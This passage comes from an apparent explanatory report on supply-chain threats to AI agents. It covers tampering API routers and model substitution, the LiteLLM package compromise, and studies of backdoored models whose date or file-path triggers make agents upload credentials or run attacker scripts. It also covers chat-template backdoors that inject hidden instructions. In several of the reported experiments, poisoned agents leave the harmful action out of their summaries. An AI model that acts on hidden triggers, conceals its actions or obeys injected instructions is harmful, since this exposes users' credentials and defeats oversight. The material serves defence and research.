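
The rate also doesn't apply to established gateways such as OpenRouter or Amazon's Bedrock. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates that anyone can install account for most of the free routers. The study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. An established gateway has a known owner, contracts and a reputation to lose, unlike an anonymous seller of cheap access. The 2.1% is a share of routers, so it doesn't measure how many users or requests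 the dishonest ones handled.

An honest router operator may still pass requests to a dishonest one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other operators began sending their own customers' traffic through them. The decoys processed about two billion tokens and captured 99 credentials in 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was executing commands without asking for approval. The researchers could have taken over the computer in any of those 401 sessions by changing one command, and the people using those computers had probably never heard of the decoy routers.

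### What agents do with an altered reply

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often an altered reply leads to harm, which a count of dishonest routers doesn't establish. They used four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) in isolated environments. They recorded an agent working normally on a software task, then replayed the model's replies with one harmful tool call inserted at a random turn. They wrote 400 such calls by hand and tried each on three tasks, which gave 1,200 runs per configuration.

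No agent blocked any of the harmful calls, and the more cautious settings did not help. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but in the tested version only an instruction in the prompt enforced this, so the harness ran the inserted call. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but they sent the review requests through the same router, which could tamper with the answers.

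The researchers did not test a mode in which a person approves each step, because people's decisions would have affected the results. An attentive user might have stopped some of the cruder commands. In one run, an agent fixing a bug in a code-formatting tool suddenly downloaded a script and ran it. Users who checked only whether the task succeeded would have had little evidence that anything was wrong, since success rates fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

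Luo and colleagues made their experimental router's alterations harder to detect. The router changed the executable part of a reply, then used the user's own key to have the same model rewrite the surrounding explanation to match. Because the expected model wrote the explanation, a test of writing style would not flag it.

When this attack was applied to bug fixes in Django, a widely used web framework, 69% of the altered fixes failed a hidden security check but passed the public tests that a developer would run. On APPS, a larger set of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness. On a benchmark of general agent tasks, the router redirected the agent while still letting the user's task finish in 89.1% of cases, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection. The difference makes sense because prompt injection works only if the model follows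 the injected instructions, whereas a router can write the action itself.

### Defences on the user's machine

Liu's and Fu's groups both tested defences that users can install without a provider's help. An allowlist lets commands contact only approved web domains and install only approved packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. A third defence bypasses the router and sends each call to a second model, which judges the call before the harness executes it.

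| Defence | Tested by | Harmful calls caught | Harmless calls affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Liu and colleagues | 100% | 1.0% of harmless commands blocked |
| Allowlist | Fu and colleagues | 31–44% | 30–44% of all blocked calls were harmless |
| Anomaly screening | Liu and colleagues | 89% of rewritten commands, 50% of swapped packages | 6.7% of harmless calls flagged |
| Review by a second model | Fu and colleagues | 39–64% | 9–53% of all blocked calls were harmless |

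The two allowlist results differ so much largely because the attacks differed. Liu's group generated commands that fetched code from unapproved domains or installed unapproved packages, and an allowlist checks for both. Of the 400 harmful calls in Fu's set, 123 created or edited files, and a faulty line of code may contain no domain or package name for the allowlist to reject. Crosley also reports that the allowlist with the perfect score failed every time once an attacker knew about it. The attacker placed the harmful code on an approved domain or hid it in a local script that a later command would run.

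Anomaly screening has a similar trade-off. When Liu and colleagues tuned it to flag only 1% of harmless calls, it caught 43.5% of the rewritten commands and almost none of the swapped packages. They also tested logging every request and reply. The log doesn't block attacks, but it shows afterward which sessions went through the router.

An allowlist is still worth having for the accountant. Filing invoices requires few packages and web addresses, so the list can be short, and an attacker who sells cheap access to thousands of strangers may not bother to work around it. A developer who installs new packages every day would get more false alarms and less protection. In both cases, a command that passes the check may not have been written by the model.

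### Paying for one model and getting another

A router can also send the request to a different model, which can lower the quality of the work and expose the user to a different developer and different weaknesses. This matters because the user may have chosen the original model because its developer seemed trustworthy or because it resists prompt injection.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. One service charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini and returned answers that matched a Qwen model. About 45.8% of the endpoints in that study failed a fingerprint check, according to Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*

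*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways and also found silent substitutions, along with bills that did not match the advertised prices. One test gave the model a user's preference, changed it partway through a 25-turn conversation, and asked for it at the end. Through some gateways, the model's recall was worse than it should have been. One possible cause is that a gateway silently drops part of the history to save money. If the dropped part contained the accountant's instruction never to send an email without asking, the agent could send one without asking.

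A dishonest seller can make substitution harder to detect by replacing only some of the replies. If a fraction ε of requests goes to a substitute, the customer receives a mixture:

*Q* = (1 − ε)*P* + ε*R*

Here *P* is the range of answers the advertised model gives and *R* is the substitute's range. Zhang and colleagues estimate ε by asking for random numbers and strings, because each model's choices are biased in their own way. They first measure how often the genuine model gives answers that look unusual for that model (*a*), and how often the substitute gives such answers (*q*). If a fraction *f* of the audited answers looks unusual, the estimate is (*f* − *a*)/(*q* − *a*). For example, if *a* is 5%, *q* is 65% and *f* is 23%, the seller is replacing about 30% of the replies.

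In their tests, the method caught substitution at that level 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. Those figures cover only pairs of models that it could tell apart well enough. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between providers to quantisation and to the low-level code that runs the model. A failed fingerprint check can therefore mean that a provider compresses its models, which may matter to the customer but isn't fraud.

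In the most recent measurement, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to two current models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, from 20 relays (another name for routers). They asked questions that the genuine models usually get right and cheaper models get wrong. They flagged nine relays for answers that differed from the official model's, and seven of those were among the ten cheapest. In the worst case, a relay selling Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official service.

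When the researchers tested again 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine still differed. Another relay, which charged official prices and had passed the first time, now scored about 25 points below the official GPT-6 Astra, a gap that a test on the day of purchase would have missed. Given the same questions about recent events, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the events had not yet happened, as one would expect if part of the traffic were reaching an older model.

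Wu and colleagues do not accuse these relays of substituting models, because added instructions or different settings could also change the answers. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for the same request, which hidden instructions could explain. A relay that passes the test may still be substituting some answers. In simulations that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

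In the same study, Wu and colleagues screened 3,332 replies to coding and set-up requests and found no confirmed cases of injected code. This fits with Liu's results, since Wu's team chose relays with English websites and ordinary card or PayPal payments. The tests also involved no secrets, long sessions or executed commands, so they would have missed an attack that waited for any of these. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls even though the request had explicitly disabled tools. The calls named a harmless dummy tool, and the researchers could not tell whether the relay, the provider or a faulty format conversion had produced them. A harness should reject such calls whatever their origin.

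### The LiteLLM compromise

Attackers can also compromise a legitimate gateway. LiteLLM is open-source software that lets a team run its own router instead of trusting an outside operator. Users had downloaded its packaged server image more than 240 million times by mid-2026, according to Fu and colleagues.

On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) traces the attack to a stolen publishing token, exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that the LiteLLM team used in its release process. Liu and colleagues instead attribute it to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package in place of the intended one, and Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing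 layer* repeats this explanation. The maintainers' account, which is probably more reliable, agrees with GitLab's.

The malicious versions collected credentials and files and sent them to a remote server. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that they could also spread through Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of servers that run programs together. FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. While people were discussing the attack on LiteLLM's GitHub page, the owner's account closed the thread and hundreds of bots filled it with spam, so FutureSearch suspected that the attackers controlled the account.

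Sources disagree on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, whereas NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the first upload at 10:39. Anyone who installed either version that day should replace every credential the package could reach. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* (2026) says that the maintainers found no sign of tampering in the previous 20 versions and that an outside firm checked their work.

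GitLab's advisory describes theft and does not mention altered tool calls. Liu and colleagues still treat the incident as an example of injection at scale, because the attackers' code ran inside a router and could have rewritten any reply that passed through, whether or not it did.

Running a router also means keeping it up to date. Crosley describes a later flaw in LiteLLM that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose. Every final release before 9 August 2026 has this flaw.

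### Targeted replies and fixed files

An accountant who drops the router and connects directly to a provider no longer has to worry about dishonest intermediaries, but the provider still produces every reply. Luo's and Fu's groups both assume that the provider is honest, and nothing they tested protects against a dishonest one. If a provider sent a harmful command, its signature would only confirm that the command came from the provider.

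A provider can choose how to handle each request, so it could alter a single reply to one customer and leave every other reply unchanged. An intruder who took control of the software running the model could do the same. The accountant could see from the log that the command had arrived, but not whether the provider, an intruder or an ordinary mistake by the model had caused it. Sending the same request again would not help much, because the provider could answer with the normal model, and even an unaltered model often gives different answers to the same prompt.

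A backdoor in a downloaded model gives an attacker less freedom because it can respond only to the text the model receives. It cannot count requests across separate sessions, as the router with the 50-request delay did, or look up a customer's account. A publisher could choose a company's name as the trigger, but strangers could also download and test the file containing the backdoor.

Users can check whether they have the same file by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents that differ if the files do. If the accountant's local agent runs a suspicious command, an investigator can rerun that turn from the file and the saved inputs as often as necessary, changing the date or the firm's name to see what affects the result. Reproducing the exact reply requires the same software, settings and random seed, and small numerical differences between machines can still alter it.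 Even then, the file and inputs remain available, and researchers elsewhere can repeat the test on their own copies.

All of this helps only after somebody becomes suspicious, and most people who download a model will never test it for hidden behaviour. The first harmful command from a fixed model file can do as much damage as an altered reply from a provider.

### Repairs and recalls

The power to change replies also lets a provider fix a faulty model. If researchers discover that a phrase makes the model leak passwords, the provider can replace the model or filter the phrase, and every customer gets the fix on their next request. A publisher of open weights can issue a warning and a corrected version, but it cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded. Other people may also have quantised the faulty version and published it under new names.

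Software packages have the same problem. PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM releases within hours, but they stayed on every machine that had installed them until someone deleted them. Customers who used LiteLLM's official server image were not affected, because the image specified exact versions of its components and so did not pick up the new release. Keeping to a known version blocks good updates as well as bad ones, so a user who pins a model has to watch for warnings about it.

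### When a provider has to withdraw a model

A provider can also lose the right to offer a model it wants to keep serving. The US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June 2026 until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Owners of agents built around either model needed a replacement model and had to check that it handled the same tools and instructions safely.

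Smaller interruptions happen with less notice. During Wu's study, one relay disabled three of the researchers' keys after the model refused requests on safety grounds. The researchers could not determine why the keys were disabled. Another relay began requiring a particular coding program, so they could not test that relay again.

When a model is withdrawn, a router can reduce the disruption by switching to another one that the user approved in advance. Without that approval, the switch is another silent substitution. An order against the developer would not stop a local copy from working, but it could stop companies from hosting the model and stop the developer from publishing fixes, so the accountant might never receive one.

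## Can open weights be trained to act against their user on a hidden signal?

Researchers have repeatedly trained language models to behave well until a chosen signal appears and then act against the user. Early versions wrote harmful text or flawed code, while newer ones can use an agent's tools to steal credentials or delete files. In every case the researchers played the attacker and used test systems, and none of this is evidence that a publisher has released such a model.

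### How training ties an action to a trigger

Each training example pairs a context with the text that should follow it, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make that text more probable after that context. An attacker who controls some of the examples can therefore teach the model a rule that applies only in certain contexts.

Suppose an attacker wants a bookkeeping model to start stealing credentials in 2027. The attacker trains it on examples in which it files an invoice, some dated before 2027 and others dated in 2027. In the 2027 examples, the model also uploads the user's credentials. The year is the only part of the context that predicts the upload, so training makes the upload depend on the year.

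Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a backdoor as a learned "conditional instruction" rather than malicious code. A virus scanner can look for code that runs when someone opens a model file, but this instruction exists only in the model's parameters. Some attackers may not need training examples. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, confirms that the method involves no retraining.

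The trigger can be anything the harness puts into the model's context. If the trigger is a secret phrase, the attacker has to get it to the agent, perhaps in an email or on a web page. But a harness often supplies the date, the current folder and the list of available tools automatically, so an attacker who uses one of these as the trigger doesn't have to contact the victim.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

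Two conditional probabilities describe how well a backdoor works:

attack success rate = P(harmful action | trigger present)

false activation rate = P(harmful action | trigger absent)

An attacker wants the first to be close to 1 and the second close to 0. A benchmark averages over whatever test cases it contains. If a fraction *t* of the cases include the trigger, the share *h* in which the harmful action appears is

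*h* = *t* × (attack success rate) + (1 − *t*) × (false activation rate)

The people who write benchmarks don't know the trigger, so their tests usually don't contain it. The score is then the same whether the backdoor works every time or never.

Running more tests helps only if the trigger turns up in them. If a phrase occurs in one request in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 requests will include it a little under 10% of the time. If the trigger is a future date, ordinary requests won't include it before then, however many are tested. The accountant could use the bookkeeping model every working day of 2026 without a problem, and from 1 January 2027 every request would contain the trigger.

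### Sleeper Agents and the 250 documents

The experiment Gold cites, in which the year triggered exploitable code, comes from *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic. They put their backdoored models through several kinds of safety training, none of which removed the backdoors, as Microsoft notes. This is probably because such a model already behaves well without the trigger, so safety training on ordinary requests has little to correct.

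Hubinger's group had full control of the training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) examined how much poisoned data an outsider would have to contribute. They planted a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, making the models useless when the trigger appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size they tested, and one person can easily write or generate that many. Poisoning would become harder as datasets grew if an attacker instead needed a fixed percentage of the training data.

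### The SilentCall experiment

Souly's group left open whether the same would hold for agents. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) took up that question. In its scenario, the attacker publishes a useful open-weight model and expects people to choose it for its benchmark scores. A new user may check each tool call at first. After weeks of good results, the user lets the harness approve calls automatically and reads only the agent's summary.

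The researchers used two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on many laptops. They generated conversations in which an assistant does software work through shell commands, and made a clean and a poisoned copy of each. The clean copy had a date before 2026, while the poisoned copy had a date in 2026 and an extra command that uploaded the machine's environment variables, settings in which developers often keep passwords and keys. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on both copies, which means they trained the existing models further on a smaller set of examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned another version of each model on the clean copies alone.

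They tested every model on 1,000 new requests with an earlier year and the same 1,000 requests with the year 2026:

| Model | Correct tool call, no trigger | Harmful call, trigger present | Harmful call, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, clean data only | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 billion parameters, three poisoned versions | 88.0–88.7% | 99.6–99.7% | 0–0.3% |
| 8 billion parameters, clean data only | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
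| 8 billion parameters, three poisoned versions | 89.0–89.7% | 99.7–99.9% | 0.3–0.6% |

Two of the three poisoned versions also went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it examples. This did not make the attack more reliable in the main test, so a publisher could plant such an attack with ordinary fine-tuning alone.

When the poisoned models used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token, none of their replies mentioned the upload. With more random sampling, fewer than 0.4% did. When the researchers placed the same upload in an original model's history, the model mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies. The poisoned models learned to leave it out without separate training for secrecy, because the replies in their training examples never mentioned it.

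The upload accompanied the correct tool call 95 to 97% of the time. The accountant would find the invoice in the right folder and read an accurate message saying where it was. The upload command would appear only in the harness's log of tool calls.

Pallakonda and colleagues also ran 18 standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. The poisoned versions of the larger model averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original. Some individual scores moved much further, rising 16 to 18 points on a set of difficult science questions and falling 6 to 8 points on one test of tool use. The clean comparison model's scores moved in the same direction on both.

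The smaller model's benchmark scores fell by 5.9 to 6.6 points on average after poisoning, but the clean comparison model's fell by 7.2. Someone who noticed the drop would reasonably have blamed the fine-tuning. Safety benchmarks did not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones either, though the other three detection methods the researchers tried did.

These results come from two small models in one family, with one trigger and one payload (the harmful action that the trigger sets off). The upload command never varied, and a model may learn a fixed command more easily than how to search an unfamiliar computer for something worth stealing. The test requests also came from the same generator as the training conversations, so the 99.6% success rate is for requests similar to the model's training data and could be lower in a real office.

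### How many poisoned examples it takes

Pallakonda and colleagues trained the smaller model 161 times to find out how much poisoned data the attack needs. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

The backdoor never took hold in runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Successful backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. The share of poisoned examples was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor would take hold. It did so in 22 of the 48 runs with a share of 25 to 35%, but in only 6 of the 17 runs with a share of 35 to 45%.

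The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Where poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 installed backdoors had a false activation rate of 2% or less, compared with 31 of 36 in the other runs. Most of the heavily poisoned models would have revealed the backdoor in ordinary use by activating it without the signal.

A developer who fine-tunes a model on someone else's dataset would see no warning during training. In four runs on the same data, the training loss, which measures how poorly a model fits its examples, was almost identical, but the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

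The sweep's results are consistent with Souly's finding that adding clean data does not dilute the poison. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the results can't establish that 1,000 poisoned examples would be enough in a dataset of a million. Souly's experiments covered much larger datasets, though with a simpler behaviour.

### Coding agents on unfamiliar projects

A backdoor is of little use to an attacker if it works only on tasks that resemble its training data. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues from Northeastern University and Microsoft tested whether a backdoor also works on other tasks in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they act. They ran Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in three harnesses: Claude Code, Codex and the open-source Pi.

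Their trigger was a phrase the agent came across during its work, for instance in a file it had opened. Depending on the version, the agent then deleted its working folder, set up the machine to send the attacker every later command, or opened a connection that let the attacker control the machine. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the action took effect, which is stricter than counting tool calls.

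The attack succeeded 85.9% to 100% of the time on tasks like those in the training data. The researchers then hid the trigger in five popular public software projects that had not been part of the poisoned training. In these projects, the attack never worked when the training data had at least ten clean examples for every poisoned one. It worked 33% to 63% of the time with more poisoned examples, and 84% to 95% of the time with the most. In eleven of twelve conditions, the attack never activated without the trigger. In the other, it did so 5% of the time on average.

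This is a reason to be careful with the SilentCall figure, and with any claim that a few examples will backdoor a modern agent. Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models.

When the backdoors worked, the models also acknowledged the trigger and the harmful action in their written reasoning. Versions without this visible reasoning worked on the unfamiliar projects 1% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger. A person or program reading the reasoning might have noticed the backdoor. But Syros and colleagues describe other research in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked innocent, so clean reasoning doesn't prove that a model is safe.

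The backdoor also worked in harnesses that weren't used to plant it. The researchers recorded the poisoned examples in Claude Code, where the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the smaller model and 91% with the larger. The rates were 74% and 77% in Pi, and 37% and 63% in Codex, which expects shell commands in a different form.

An attacker can also restrict a backdoor to one harness. In another version, the phrase worked only if the model's list of tools included one specific to Claude Code. With that tool listed, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger. It never succeeded with the tool removed, or in Pi. A reviewer who had guessed the phrase would still have found nothing by testing the model in a different harness, or in Claude Code without that tool.

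Planting the backdoor lowered both models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The smaller model fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and the larger from 54.3% to 47.4%. A short period of reinforcement learning brought the smaller model back to 40.9%, while its attack success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model showed no improvement, finishing at 47.3%, although it recovered a little under half of the loss when the researchers excluded tasks that ran past the time limit.

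Syros and colleagues write that a poisoned model can outperform the clean one, which would give people a reason to adopt it. When every task is counted, that happened with the smaller model on one of the two benchmarks. The gain probably came from extra training, since the clean model had not received the same reinforcement learning. A real attacker could still offer the same improvement, and users comparing scores would not know where it came from.

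### Three ways into an agent's training

An honest publisher can also release a backdoored model without knowing it. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three points where an outsider could insert a backdoor: the training data, the environment where a developer collects that data, and the weights of the base model. They trained one set of agents to handle customer service with tools and another to browse the web. In the main experiments, the backdoor sent private information about the user or the task to the attacker's server.

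In the first attack, the outsider supplies training data. Among about 4,000 customer-service examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97%. For the web agent, 225 was the smallest number with any effect, and 454 out of about 45,000 produced 99.1%. Both results have a sharp threshold, as in the SilentCall sweep, but the customer-service agent needed far fewer poisoned examples, so no single number seems to apply to every model and task.

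The second attack exploits a common way of producing training data. A developer records a strong model, called the teacher, carrying out many tasks, then trains a smaller model on the recordings. Suppose a developer records the teacher downloading invoices from hundreds of supplier websites. On one site, an attacker has hidden text instructing the teacher to post the customer's details to a certain address, and the teacher does so. If nobody removes that recording, the smaller model learns to do the same, even though the attacker never had access to the dataset.

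Boisvert and colleagues set up such an environment so that 5% of the customer-service recordings and 2.3% of the web recordings contained the harmful action. The customer-service agents trained on these recordings obeyed the hidden text in 100% of tasks, compared with 17% without that training. The web agents obeyed it in 91.65% of tasks, compared with 41%. The trigger was the prompt injection itself, so this attack makes a model much more vulnerable to a visible attack rather than training it to respond to a secret signal.

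Screening the recordings helped only a little. The best of four off-the-shelf safety models flagged 69.3% of the poisoned web recordings and no clean ones. By the researchers' count, that would have left 372 poisoned recordings, more than the 225 that had some effect in the earlier experiment.

In the third attack, a developer downloads a base model that already contains a backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean data. After thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded in more than 90% of customer-service tasks and in all of the web tasks. For the web agent, the clean data was the original dataset with the poisoned data removed, which should have given the fine-tuning a good chance of correcting the behaviour.

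Reinforcement learning did not remove a backdoor either. When the researchers rewarded a poisoned customer-service agent for completing tasks, its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its attack success rate stayed at 99.6%. The agent could complete the task and steal the data in the same session, so stealing did not lower its reward. A company that builds a product on an open base model can therefore improve the product substantially and still ship the backdoor.

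This is also the best evidence that the problem isn't confined to very small models. With 200 poisoned examples, the customer-service attack worked 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The largest is about the size of the models Caktus runs on its workstation. However, the web agents were weak by current standards. The one trained in the compromised environment completed only about 16% of its tasks.

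Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe the same danger for coding agents in *Trained to betray*, which Microsoft published on 12 November. They discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make an agent run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so their account does not independently confirm that experiment.

### Which of these attacks also threaten closed models

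Developers of closed models also train on outside data, including text from the public web. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only put documents where a developer will collect them. The documents enter pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses an enormous quantity of text. The developer then trains the model on clean data to turn it into an agent.

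The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The trigger was a rare string of characters in one version and, in the other, any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on that company's computers. The harmful command downloaded a script from the attacker's address and ran it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time, so they did not have to decide what the attack would do before poisoning the data.

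After all the clean training, the path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the next and 92.7% for the largest. The rare string worked on 10.5% of prompts for the largest. These rates are not comparable with SilentCall's, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the rate would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^32, and a *p* of about 8% would produce 92.7%. That would still be dangerous for an agent that encounters the same path many times a day.

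Syros and colleagues point out that the full attack took about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. An outsider could plausibly publish 2,500 documents, but half a million would be harder to get past a developer's filters. Success rose with model size throughout the tests, which is worrying because the leading models are far larger than 4 billion parameters. Nobody has tested whether the trend continues to that size.

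The four points of entry apply to closed models to different degrees:

| Point of entry | Who could use it | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the public web | Anyone whose pages the developer collects | Exposed, if the developer trains on web text |
| Datasets for later training | A supplier or contributor | Exposed, if the developer uses outside data |
| Websites and tools that a teacher model visits | Whoever runs the website or tool | Exposed, if the developer collects data this way |
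| Weights of a base model | The publisher of the base model | Exposed only if the developer builds on outside weights |

A developer that trains its own model from scratch avoids the last of these. It may also check its data more carefully than a volunteer who fine-tunes an open model at home, but its customers cannot confirm that, and they have no model file to inspect for a backdoor. An accountant who switches from a stranger's download to a large closed provider no longer depends on that stranger's honesty, but the provider's training data may still include web pages that an attacker wrote.

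## Can a sound model be altered between its publisher and its user?

Anyone who handles a model between its publisher and its user can change it. Even if an honest publisher trains a model on clean data and releases the weights, the accountant will probably never run those exact files. Publishers usually release weights at full precision, and volunteers and small companies make most of the smaller copies that fit on a laptop.

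### From the release to the laptop

Say the accountant wants a model with 9 billion parameters. The publisher's version takes up about 18 GB, too much for a laptop with 16 GB of memory. One person has fine-tuned the model on bookkeeping, a second has quantised that version to four bits, and a third has uploaded the quantised copy under a catchier name. The accountant searches for "bookkeeping", finds this copy, sees its high download count and installs it.

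The user's copy is probably in GGUF, a format that packs quantised weights and the settings needed to run them into one file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories. GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantised models there.

| Stage | Who can change the model | What a user could notice |
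|---|---|---|
| Publisher's release | The publisher, or anyone who takes over its account | A changed hash, if somebody recorded the old one |
| Fine-tuned version | Whoever trained it | Changed behaviour, which the user wanted anyway |
| Adapter | Its author | A separate file, unless somebody has merged it into the model |
| Quantised copy | Whoever converted it | A new hash and slightly worse answers, both normal |
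| Chat template | The publisher, the converter or anyone who repackages the file | Readable differences from the publisher's template |
| Re-upload | The uploader | An unfamiliar account name |
| File on the laptop | Anyone who can write to the disk | A changed hash |

Hashes are less useful for checking a quantised model than for confirming that two people have the same file. A quantised copy's hash never matches the original's, so the accountant can't tell from a mismatch whether someone has tampered with the model.

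The accountant could download the publisher's own release and quantise it, since the tools are free and a model of this size needs no special hardware. That would remove the need to trust the converter and the re-uploader. But the accountant would still have to either give up the bookkeeping version or trust the stranger who trained it.

### The program that assembles the prompt

A harness keeps a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the user, the model or the system (the operator's standing instructions). The model accepts only a single sequence of tokens, so on every request a small program called a chat template turns the list into that sequence and adds the markers the model learned in training. Templates can contain conditions and loops, because features such as tool calls need them.

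Fogel, of the security company Pillar Security, described in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (2025) how an attacker could use such a condition as a backdoor. Fogel, Cohen and others published the larger study in February 2026 and have since revised it. Their altered template checks the latest message for a trigger phrase and, if it finds one, puts a hidden instruction at the top of the prompt, ahead of the operator's own. The model's weights are unchanged, and it follows the instruction because it was trained to obey text in that position.

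Without the trigger phrase, the altered template produces exactly the same prompt as the original. A backdoor in the weights can activate by mistake, but this one can do so only if a user happens to type the phrase. An attacker might want that, and the phrases in the study were ordinary requests such as "please answer precisely", so victims would trigger the attack themselves.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. When the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers to factual questions, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. One model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. In another test, the instruction was to include the attacker's web address in the answer. The models did so 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a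 hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. They never did so without the trigger.

The program that loads and runs the model made little difference. Three of the models gave similar results in four such programs, because all four programs use the template that comes with the model file.

### Poisoned templates in agents

Two demonstrations used popular open-source agents without modifying them. In the first, a browser agent running Qwen3-14B bought two items from a mock shop. The trigger was the words "Card Number" and "CVV", which appear at any online checkout. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server before filling in the form, then completed the purchase normally. In three runs that never reached a checkout, it sent nothing.

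In the second, a developer asked a coding agent to make a web application "production ready". The agent did the work but added a link to the attacker's script, which it didn't mention in its summary. When somebody opened the finished application, the script stole a token that gave access to the developer's programming environment. The altered template on the developer's machine also exposed people who had never downloaded a model.

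These demonstrations involved only a handful of runs, and results from 3,868 runs on two agent benchmarks were more mixed. On AgentDojo, a set of banking, office, chat and travel tasks, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, it never succeeded more than 0.8% of the time. Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen's low figure to its long written reasoning, in which it often concentrated on the user's task or ran out of tokens. They don't consider this a safety property, but it did protect the user in most runs, and an attacker would have to find a way around it.

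Defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack. Most mark or filter text from outside, such as emails and web pages, but a template's instruction appears to come from the operator. On the second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

### Checking a template

The researchers uploaded several poisoned GGUF files to Hugging Face and later removed them. They published a screenshot of one, an altered version of Microsoft's Phi-4, showing that the site's completed scan had raised no flags. Hugging Face scans for known malware and unsafe code, and the template contained neither. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, but neither company committed to a fix.

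Still, a template is the easiest part of the download to check, because it is readable text. A user can extract it from the file and compare it line by line with the one on the publisher's page. The backdoors in the study added fewer than ten lines. Many programs that run GGUF files also let the user supply a template, so the accountant could use the publisher's.

Comparison with the official template works less well for people who want a modified one, such as the templates Caktus takes from a volunteer. It would flag every useful fix the volunteer had made, so somebody has to read each revision and decide which changes are harmless before pinning it.

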